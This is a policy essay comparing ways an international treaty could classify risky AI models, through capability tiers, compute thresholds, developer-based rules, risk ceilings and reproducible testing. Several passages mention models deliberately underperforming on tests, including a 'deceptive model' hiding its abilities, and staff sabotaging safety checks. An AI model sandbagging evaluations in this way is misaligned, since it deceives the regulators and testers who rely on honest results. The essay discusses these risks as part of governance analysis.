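This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Both link a level of danger directly to a set of precautions, as a treaty schedule does. But radioactive material, pathogens and chemicals are easier to identify than an AI model's abilities. Six months also seems a short time to produce the biological test that Anterola and colleagues could not find.

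Other countries could compare a published scale with their own rules and object to particular levels, which they cannot do with the White House's secret threshold. But the paper's list of hazards omits automated AI research, the one level that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have and that the Chinese framework's preface also touches on.

### What states would have to add

Negotiators could start with the lower biological level, on which the companies agree most. They could define it as covering any model that gives people with basic technical training a large uplift in making a known biological weapon. They would then have to choose a baseline, such as the best AI tools of 2023, and say how large an uplift counts. Once the definition was in a treaty, a developer could no longer change it alone, and states would need an amendment procedure much faster than the one for chemicals.

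The treaty would also need a rule for uncertain cases, since no full biological test exists yet. It could let a developer place a model in the tier provisionally. The developer would then have to guard the weights and restrict access, but the listing would not be a finding that the model is dangerous. It could expire after a year unless new evidence supported it. To keep developers from avoiding the tier by not investigating what their models can do, the treaty could automatically include any model that scored above an agreed mark on simpler tests, until the developer showed that it didn't belong.

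Duties would also have to be specific. Anthropic used to attach detailed lists of controls to future levels but found them too rigid, and it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about when such an argument is good enough. States could set a few fixed minimum duties, such as a standard for protecting the weights, and let developers argue their case on the rest before a common body.

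The duties would have to bind developers that have no framework and those that would prefer a weaker one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the state cannot penalise one for missing a common minimum. A company could therefore escape a penalty by promising less in its framework. Under a treaty, each government would have to write the same minimum into its national law.

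Many governments would need new powers to do this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons, identifies gaps in the United Kingdom's powers to access models, verify companies' safety claims and stop dangerous activity. It also notes that some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed. A treaty would have to require the tests for the stricter tiers before any such release.

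## The case for listing something other than models

Testers can assign a model to a capability tier only after it has been trained. By the time they find out what it can do, its developer may have put it to use or a thief may have copied it. Some advocates of AI regulation would therefore control the computing power used for training, or the companies that train models. Others would set a limit on the risk itself and let developers decide how to stay below it.

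### Training compute as the trigger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a government can require strong security while a model is still training. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

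Compute also tracks cost. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They think capability tests do worse on most of these points. A company can choose easy tests or train a model to underperform on them, but with the same training methods it cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model.

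Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, because it predicts danger indirectly. Compute predicts a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text), loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but each of these links is imperfect. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and guard the weights, and could drop the precautions if the model turned out to be harmless. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

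### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligent AI until somebody can build it safely, would use compute to decide what to forbid. This was not its first choice. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limits on capabilities would be ideal, but that people only learn a model's capabilities after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets these limits:

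| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list. |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

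People could go on using existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²². Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, but would find it hard to break the ban. MIRI admits that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters this small.

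The ban would start well below the leading models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not think the models of that time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to forecast the results of larger runs, but these predict loss rather than particular abilities, and they assume that the data and methods stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

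MIRI also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and better methods would make a run of 10²⁴ operations more dangerous in the meantime. Countries have previously accepted arms limits below their existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

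A fixed compute limit keeps working only if training methods stop improving, so the draft would also ban some AI research. This ban is probably the draft's most intrusive part, since governments would have to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to find out who was working on forbidden ideas. A capability tier doesn't need such a ban, because it applies regardless of how a developer trained the model.

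The draft does avoid the chemical treaty's slow amendment process. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, approved it unanimously. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 states that decides by majority. Neither the United States nor China could block a change alone under that version, which may make the treaty harder for them to accept.

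### Hooker's objections and the replies

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and more computing time when answering can make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. Hooker also notes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number, and that the laws don't specify how to count operations. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, makes a shorter version of the case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which warns that developers may game the threshold instead of making their models safer.

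Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by their number of weights, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. But a small model that beats a large one may have taken more compute to train. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, while training one with 176 billion weights on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³. Hooker is still right that better methods get more out of the same compute.

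Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a first filter, which can catch some harmless models because later tests will clear them. They also see better methods as gradual progress that regulators can follow, not as a way to evade the rule. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. This seems right for new dangers but is less reassuring about old ones, because cheaper models can later acquire the same abilities, as the downloadable GLM 5.3 showed with its attacks on Firefox.

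Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, is outdated. They gave it because later stages usually added about 1%, but by mid-2025 industry observers put those stages at 10 to 20% of the total, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). OpenAI's o1-mini, which relied heavily on later training, beat many leading models at coding and maths, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's definition includes later training, but no limit on training compute can account for the compute a model uses when it answers.

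Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and use other measures alongside compute. In a treaty, a percentile would let dangerous models drop off the list, as the EU's moving line does. A fixed number could instead put more models on the list than regulators have the staff to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 that Epoch AI had counted by June 2025.

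Unlike a list of models, a compute list covers a large training run before anyone knows what it will produce, and can't be evaded by hiding the finished model's abilities. But a list of models would cover dangerous models that took little compute, such as the security start-up's hacking model (though MIRI's lower limit would ban that one too). It could also cover dangerous biological design tools, which typically need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, according to Heim and Koessler.

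Compute may also be relatively easy for the two main powers to agree on. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has called for compute thresholds. This suggests the idea has some support outside the West, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government.

### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer rather than the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's mistakes, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The safety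 of an AI service likewise depends on what its developer does every day to monitor it and keep out attackers.

Some of the dangers they describe don't come from any one model, so a list of models might miss them. A company might fail to protect a new training method, and a foreign rival could steal it and build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. A company might also have a highly capable agent without secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model with it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous.

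Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so under a model list somebody has to decide which changes require a new test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead make a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and report major decisions in between. They also worry that if dangerous abilities triggered the rules, companies would have a reason not to look for them. A company already covered because of its spending has less reason to avoid looking. This approach would also suit the situation Anthropic declared, in which the company had reached its AI research level although no existing model had.

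A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer for those developers.

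That is a large gap for a treaty. A company could train hundreds of models at MIRI's limit, at roughly a million dollars each, without spending $1 billion. The security start-up and the maker of the protein-design tool would almost certainly be exempt, though a hazard list would cover both. Anyone who downloaded a dangerous model and fine-tuned it would almost certainly be exempt too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote for American lawmakers, and their spending trigger would need changes to work in a treaty. A billion dollars pays for more researchers where wages are lower. A military laboratory may have a secret budget and no company accounts. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count a rival's chips than to audit its spending.

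### A ceiling on risk

American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses similar limits for AI. A rule might, for example, cap the number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. A developer could then comply by adding safeguards or restricting access, without making the model less capable.

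A model's capability tier would be the same whether anyone could download it or only vetted users could access it, but the risk it adds could be very different. Suppose a treaty allowed each model to add at most 0.01 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that access to a certain model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.04 points. If anyone could download the model, it would add about 0.8 points (20 × 0.04), or 80 times the limit. If vetting kept out 99% of the groups, the model would add 0.008 points and be allowed.

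But if the model helped each group twice as much as the developer estimated, the restricted version would add 0.016 points and break the rule, and inspectors could hardly check the estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the sensible standard that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same answer. Current estimates of AI risk seem unlikely to meet that standard, and companies have barely tried to meet it. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 0% for quantifying acceptable risk, partly because it attached no probabilities to the harms it described.

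States would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. A limit for each model would not cap the total risk. If a hundred models each added 0.01 points a year, together they would add about one point, so states might need a combined ceiling and a way to share it out.

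Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide such matters for now. They recommend using risk ceilings to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. In a treaty, this approach would give negotiators a common unit for comparing a cyber tier with a biology tier, so they wouldn't accidentally tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other.

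A risk ceiling could restrict a fairly weak model that millions of criminals might use, while a capability tier would probably not restrict it. A risk ceiling could also permit a very dangerous model if its developer made a persuasive case for its safeguards. A model list would require the developer to guard the weights no matter how low it estimated the risk to be.

### Whether any such agreement is negotiable

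Many people doubt that governments would sign any of this. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that the political will does not yet exist, because neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It also concedes that its proposed treaty would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Lewis thinks negotiators would first need a shared fear of the technology. Even START, which limited weapons that both sides had feared for decades, took nine years of intermittent talks.

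MIRI responds by proposing to have a draft ready in case opinion changes, and to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. It argues that waiting also has a downside, because AI chips become harder to find and monitor as they spread.

The sceptics seem right about a ban at 10²⁴ operations, which would stop the main business of some of the world's richest companies. Their case is weaker against rules that only require developers to report and test. The EU and California already have compute thresholds, and a government could regulate its own large developers without waiting for a treaty. A ban is much harder for one country to start alone. MIRI's researchers estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

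## The case for using a compute list and a model list together

As a compromise between a compute list and a model list, a treaty could use compute, which states can know early, to determine which developers must declare their models and have them tested. The test results would then determine each model's tier.

Heim and Koessler suggest that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be. A declaration costs a large developer almost nothing, so compute is good enough to trigger one. A ban on release could cost billions, so it should depend on evidence about the model itself. Guarding the weights falls in between, so compute could trigger that duty at first and tests could later lift it.

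### Compute as a first filter

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into advice for the EU in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the JRC that Heim co-wrote. They would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators have limited staff to examine them. Their forecasts for the year from August 2025 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ operations. They therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They rely on the AI Act's exemptions to remove models that the threshold wrongly includes, and on its designations to add models that it misses.

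They also point out that test scores can help inspectors check declarations of compute. If a model does much better than its declared compute would predict, the developer may have under-reported, or may have unusually efficient methods, which a treaty body would also want to know about. If a model does much worse than its compute would predict, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the JRC's benchmark table, somebody may have run the tests badly or hidden what the model can do. Such checks would be useful because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing compute rules have no independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

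Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that also uses compute as a first filter. It would give most of the work to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They may add other measures to it.
2. Public testers examine any model above the threshold while it is still in development, with access to its inner workings.
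3. Auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
4. If the institutes decide that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the developer's government must make sure that development pauses.

The proposal does not set a compute figure. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Unlike some of those proposals, theirs would not exempt an international research laboratory.

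This treaty has no capability tiers. It treats a model's risk as either acceptable or unacceptable, which gives negotiators less to argue about. But a developer whose model's risk is just short of unacceptable has the same duties as the film studio with its harmless video model. The draft is also unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Many results will probably be inconclusive, since the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

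### The highest tier on any axis

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, combine more than two measures. They grade an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these axes indicates:

tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage tier)

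Their tiers run in the opposite order to the illustrative schedule, with Tier 3 the strictest. They also control who may use a system. Anyone could download a Tier 1 system, but only vetted organisations could use one in Tier 3. A treaty schedule would mainly control what developers must do, but it could still borrow the formula, which would prevent a company from getting a hacking model into a lower tier by calling it a teaching aid.

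Compute is one of three indicators on the capability axis, along with general benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities. Toh and Jain want compute to set "a floor, not a ceiling", so tests could raise a model's tier above what its compute indicates but could not lower it. They also want the dangerous-capability tests to be the main factor in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. These two rules seem to conflict for a model that was trained with an enormous amount of compute but turns out to be harmless.

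Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless system had an independent 10% chance of being overrated on each of the four axes, it would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending up in too high a tier. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same mistakes would affect several axes at once.

### Limits on how companies use compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for it. They wrote them for American law but consider them promising for an international agreement too:

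1. Companies temporarily stop making their best models more capable.
2. Companies reserve a minimum share of their compute for serving outside customers, such as 70%, and another for safety research that they publish, such as 25%.
3. Companies may use only models below a certain capability level to automate AI research.
4. Companies keep their risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, according to independent assessors.

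They would start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third. They think the fourth option would be best if governments could run it well, but it depends on subjective judgements. The example figure is also very high, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year.

The second option would leave only 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including training better models. The government would also track the best models' abilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including some private benchmarks. If abilities rose faster than it wanted, it could raise the minimum shares without anyone having to assign each model to a tier. This approach avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold, because the government can respond when better methods get more out of the same compute. It should also tolerate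 some noise in the scores, since the government needs to know the overall trend, not whether a particular model crosses a threshold.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how auditors could check the shares. A company would log all its computing work, sort it into categories and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their summary, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent a catastrophe, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

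Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work against the limit than let real capabilities research escape it.

For the third option, Lifland and colleagues' best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An inspector would need a date rather than a test score to check this. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule of this kind needs verified compute accounts, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

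### Four cases

The film studio's model has high compute and low capability, and the security start-up's hacking model has the reverse. Suppose there are two more. A large AI company trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it gives ordinary technicians a large uplift in cyber attacks. A university trains a small model with 10²² operations to transcribe lectures. With a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the designs would treat them roughly as follows:

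| Model | EU rules, as Erben and colleagues see them | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Toh and Jain | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's general model (high compute, high capability) | The company notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces the risks | Institutes test it during development and can require a pause | Strictest tier, for vetted organisations only | Training must fit within the company's compute limit, or the model must wait nine months before it can do AI research |
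| Film studio's model (high compute, low capability) | The studio notifies the Commission, then can argue for an exemption | Same tests and audits, but probably no pause | Stays at least in the tier that its compute indicates | Probably exempt, unless the rules treat the studio as a leading AI developer |
| Start-up's hacking model (low compute, high capability) | Below the threshold, but the Commission can designate it | Exempt, unless the institutes have added a capability measure | Strictest tier, if tests reveal what it can do | Probably exempt |
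| University's transcription model (low compute, low capability) | No systemic-risk duties | Exempt | Open to everyone | Exempt |

At the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend, the film studio would not have to notify anyone. That seems better for the studio, but the filter would also miss more models like the start-up's.

The start-up is the hardest case for all four designs. Toh and Jain's rule puts the start-up's model in the right tier, but only after somebody tests it, and a compute threshold gives nobody a reason to test it. A model below the threshold may also become dangerous only when its users let it run for a long time, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on the compute used to run models.

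A combined treaty would therefore need a second way to find models for testing. It could make developers declare any model they trained specifically for a listed hazard, whatever its compute. It could also set lower thresholds for some fields. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, partly because so many groups can afford to train biological tools.

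### When the two lists disagree

A treaty could put a model in a strict tier if either list covers it, or only if both do. It could also use test results only to raise a model above the tier set by its compute, or only to lower it.

When test results are clear, letting them overrule a model's compute-based tier in only one direction has the same result as one of the simpler rules. If tests can only raise the tier, a model ends up in the strict tier when either its compute or its capability is high. If tests can only lower it, both must be high. The rules can differ when a model is untested or its results are unclear. A high-compute model then stays in the strict tier if tests can only lower its tier, because nobody has cleared it, but a rule that requires both leaves it out because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

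The EU also puts capability ahead of compute when it decides which models are general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model above the threshold of 10²³ operations that can only transcribe speech. The model does not count as general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

To compare the options with invented numbers, suppose 100 models are above the compute threshold and 20 of them are dangerous. Another 1,000 are below it, and 10 of those are dangerous. Tests miss one dangerous model in five and wrongly flag one harmless model in ten. Developers trained 60 of the models below the threshold specifically for a listed hazard, including all 10 dangerous ones.

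| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either list suffices, and inspectors test every small model | 1,000 | 2 | 179 |
| Either list suffices, and inspectors test only the specialised small models | 60 | 2 | 85 |
| Both lists are required | 100 | 14 | 8 |
| Inspectors test all large models and the specialised small ones, and the results alone decide | 160 | 6 | 13 |

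A treaty that covers only models on both lists would miss the most dangerous ones, because nobody examines models below the compute threshold. Covering every model on either list would restrict 80 large models that are harmless. States might accept this if the only duty were to guard the weights, since a developer cannot undo a theft, but they would be much less likely to accept a ban on release. It therefore seems best to require developers to guard the weights of any model on either list, at least until tests clear it, and to ban a model's release only on the basis of test results.

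It is harder to decide how easily tests should be able to clear a model. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But Heim and Koessler warn that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, and that a company or a deceptive model may deliberately underperform on tests.

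Righetti's argument works if the testers got the model's best performance, which a developer facing a ban would want to prevent. A treaty should probably require more evidence to lower a model's tier than to raise it. A single repeatable demonstration of a realistic attack might be enough to raise it, while lowering it might take failed attempts by several independent teams with full access to the model. Toh and Jain similarly suggest letting regulators place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing evidence of safety.

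### Amending both lists together

Even if the two lists matched when the treaty was signed, they would soon stop matching. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If it takes 10²⁵ operations to train a model with Tier 2 abilities today, it would take about 2.8 × 10²³ in two years (10²⁵ ÷ 36). Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept up with the largest models would rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ over the same period. That would be roughly 600 to 900 times the compute needed to train a model with Tier 2 abilities, so the threshold would not catch every such model.

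States should therefore not raise the compute threshold without checking the effect on the model list. The treaty could require whoever proposes an increase to show how inspectors would still find dangerous models below the new threshold. This is also a reason to let one technical body propose changes to both lists, since a slow procedure like the CWC's could leave one list years behind the other.

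Lowering the threshold causes a different problem. A model trained in 2024 with 10²⁴ operations and the methods of the time could end up above the new threshold, although it is no more dangerous than before. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may need to take development dates into account. A treaty could compare each model with the threshold in force when its training began.

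The treaty could also have separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, as the CWC does. Developers might have to declare models above 10²⁴ operations and submit those above 10²⁵ for full tests. Inspectors could test a random sample of the models in between. If some of them had Tier 2 abilities, states would know to lower the upper threshold.

The capability list needs maintenance too, because benchmarks become outdated even if the treaty's danger threshold stays the same. Suppose Tier 2 begins at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's formula gives a model at that level an expected score of 88% on a test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. If inspectors replace that test with one that has the same slope but a difficulty of 160, the score written in the treaty would have to fall to 27% for Tier 2 to begin at the same capability.

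Epoch AI already publishes curves for making such conversions, but they depend on the statistical model behind the index. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) re-estimates the index with four kinds of ability instead of one. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when AI passes various levels of human skill by a few months to years. States would be wise to agree on a conversion method before they know whose models it will favour. They could also keep a few older models near the line and check that the new test puts them on the same side as the old one.

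### A fixed danger line or one that follows the best models

Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold should show regulators what is coming or cover every model with a given level of capability. A threshold that moves with the best models suits the first purpose, and a fixed threshold suits the second. A treaty with two lists can serve both purposes by letting the compute threshold follow the largest training runs while keeping the capability tiers fixed.

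This only works if a tested model keeps its tier when the compute threshold rises, so that dangerous old models stay on the list. States could still remove a model if the danger had fallen, and Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at managing the risks. For example, if companies had fixed the kinds of flaws that an old hacking model could find, there would be little reason to keep restricting it. It is harder to imagine the danger falling in this way for a model that helps people make pathogens.

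Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would save states from negotiating every change, but one company could raise the threshold for everyone. If it announced a run of 10²⁸ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷ and smaller rivals would escape testing. Erben and colleagues worry that companies would disclose or withhold information to influence the threshold, and governments would have the same incentive under a treaty.

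The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule also follows the best models, and it becomes stricter as progress speeds up. Anterola and colleagues calculated a baseline pace for Anthropic of about 16 points a year on the company's version of the index. At that pace, the models allowed to do AI research would be 12 points behind the newest ones. At the recent pace of about 44 points a year, they would be 33 points behind. This may already matter, because *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets an investigation by METR as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

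But under the nine-month rule, every model eventually becomes available for AI research, however capable it is. That makes sense if the aim is to give people more time to study each generation of models before it helps build the next. It would make less sense for a model that could help almost anyone make a pathogen, unless vaccines or other defences were ready within nine months.

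## Whether capability can be measured reproducibly enough

Any treaty that lists models needs test results, and a government whose leading company stands to lose billions will look for reasons to dispute them. It could object that the same test would give a different result if run again, that its own laboratory got a lower score, or that the test has little to do with the danger. More questions and more runs make a result easier to repeat, and agreed procedures bring different laboratories' results closer together, but neither helps if the test measures the wrong thing.

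### Sampling error and guard bands

Suppose Tier 2 begins at 60% on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-diamond. A certain model would get 62% right if testers could ask it every possible question of that kind. They can only ask 198, and some sets of 198 will happen to suit the model better than others. The typical size of this error is

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points

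The model belongs in Tier 2, but about 28% of the time a single test would put it below the line.

States could allow for this with a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score that triggers the duties. To miss no more than 5% of models whose true score is exactly 60%, they would have to set the trigger 1.645 standard errors below the limit, near 54%. That trigger would wrongly place a model with a true score of 56% in the tier about 69% of the time. Using four times as many questions would halve the guard band and allow a trigger near 57%.

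A guard band can also work in the other direction, in favor of the party being measured. Traffic police often subtract a little from a speed reading to avoid fining innocent drivers. An equal allowance for developers would put the treaty's trigger near 66%, and the model with a true score of 62% would fall below it about 86% of the time. The direction of the guard band therefore matters at least as much as its width, and negotiators would have to settle it openly.

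States could avoid some of this error by fixing the question set. If the treaty defines Tier 2 as 60% on exactly these 198 questions, the error from drawing questions disappears, because the score no longer stands for performance on a wider set. The model may still answer the same question differently each time, but testers can average that out over repeated runs. The sampling error returns when inspectors replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. It also remains if states want the score to measure skill in biology more broadly. A fixed set is most useful for comparing a new model with a reference model, since both face the same easy and hard questions.

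Run-to-run variation is hard to remove at the source. Testers can set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that answers still vary, for instance because of how the company hosting the model groups requests together. (NAAIMES is the current name of the international network of government AI safety institutes.)

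The variation is larger on long tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, had two models attempt 79 hacking tasks ten times each. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 45 of the tasks, and the other had a mix on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

A treaty would also have to say what counts as success. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its average score on that task is 20%, but it has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. The average is more relevant to an attacker who gets only one try, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed.

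### What happened when laboratories compared results

The institutes' network, which does not include China, has run three joint testing exercises. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the results come from governments that are mostly on good terms.

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used public tests of school maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and multilingual knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

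| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, at first 89.9% | 77.5% | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five points. They shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After they fixed these problems, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. Length limits also caused DeepSeek-R1's implausibly low rank in the JRC's table.

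On SQuAD 2.0, the American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team with the same weights because it put more work into its instructions, not because of a bug. That gap is nearly three times the standard error in the 198-question example. Averaging over more runs would not have closed it, because each team would have kept getting its own score.

The second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led in February 2025, looked at how results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

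The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Seah and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *International joint testing exercise*, from the British institute UK AISI, reports that one AI grader disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases and another in about 28%, and that they were too lenient in most languages. Two laboratories could therefore report different results from the same transcripts because one used human graders and the other used a model.

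In the other part, on hacking, British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on the 79 tasks mentioned above, from a set called Intercode, and on a harder set called Cybench. They agreed on a baseline, then divided up the settings to vary. The results therefore show how much settings matter, but not how much laboratories' results would differ if each tested a model independently.

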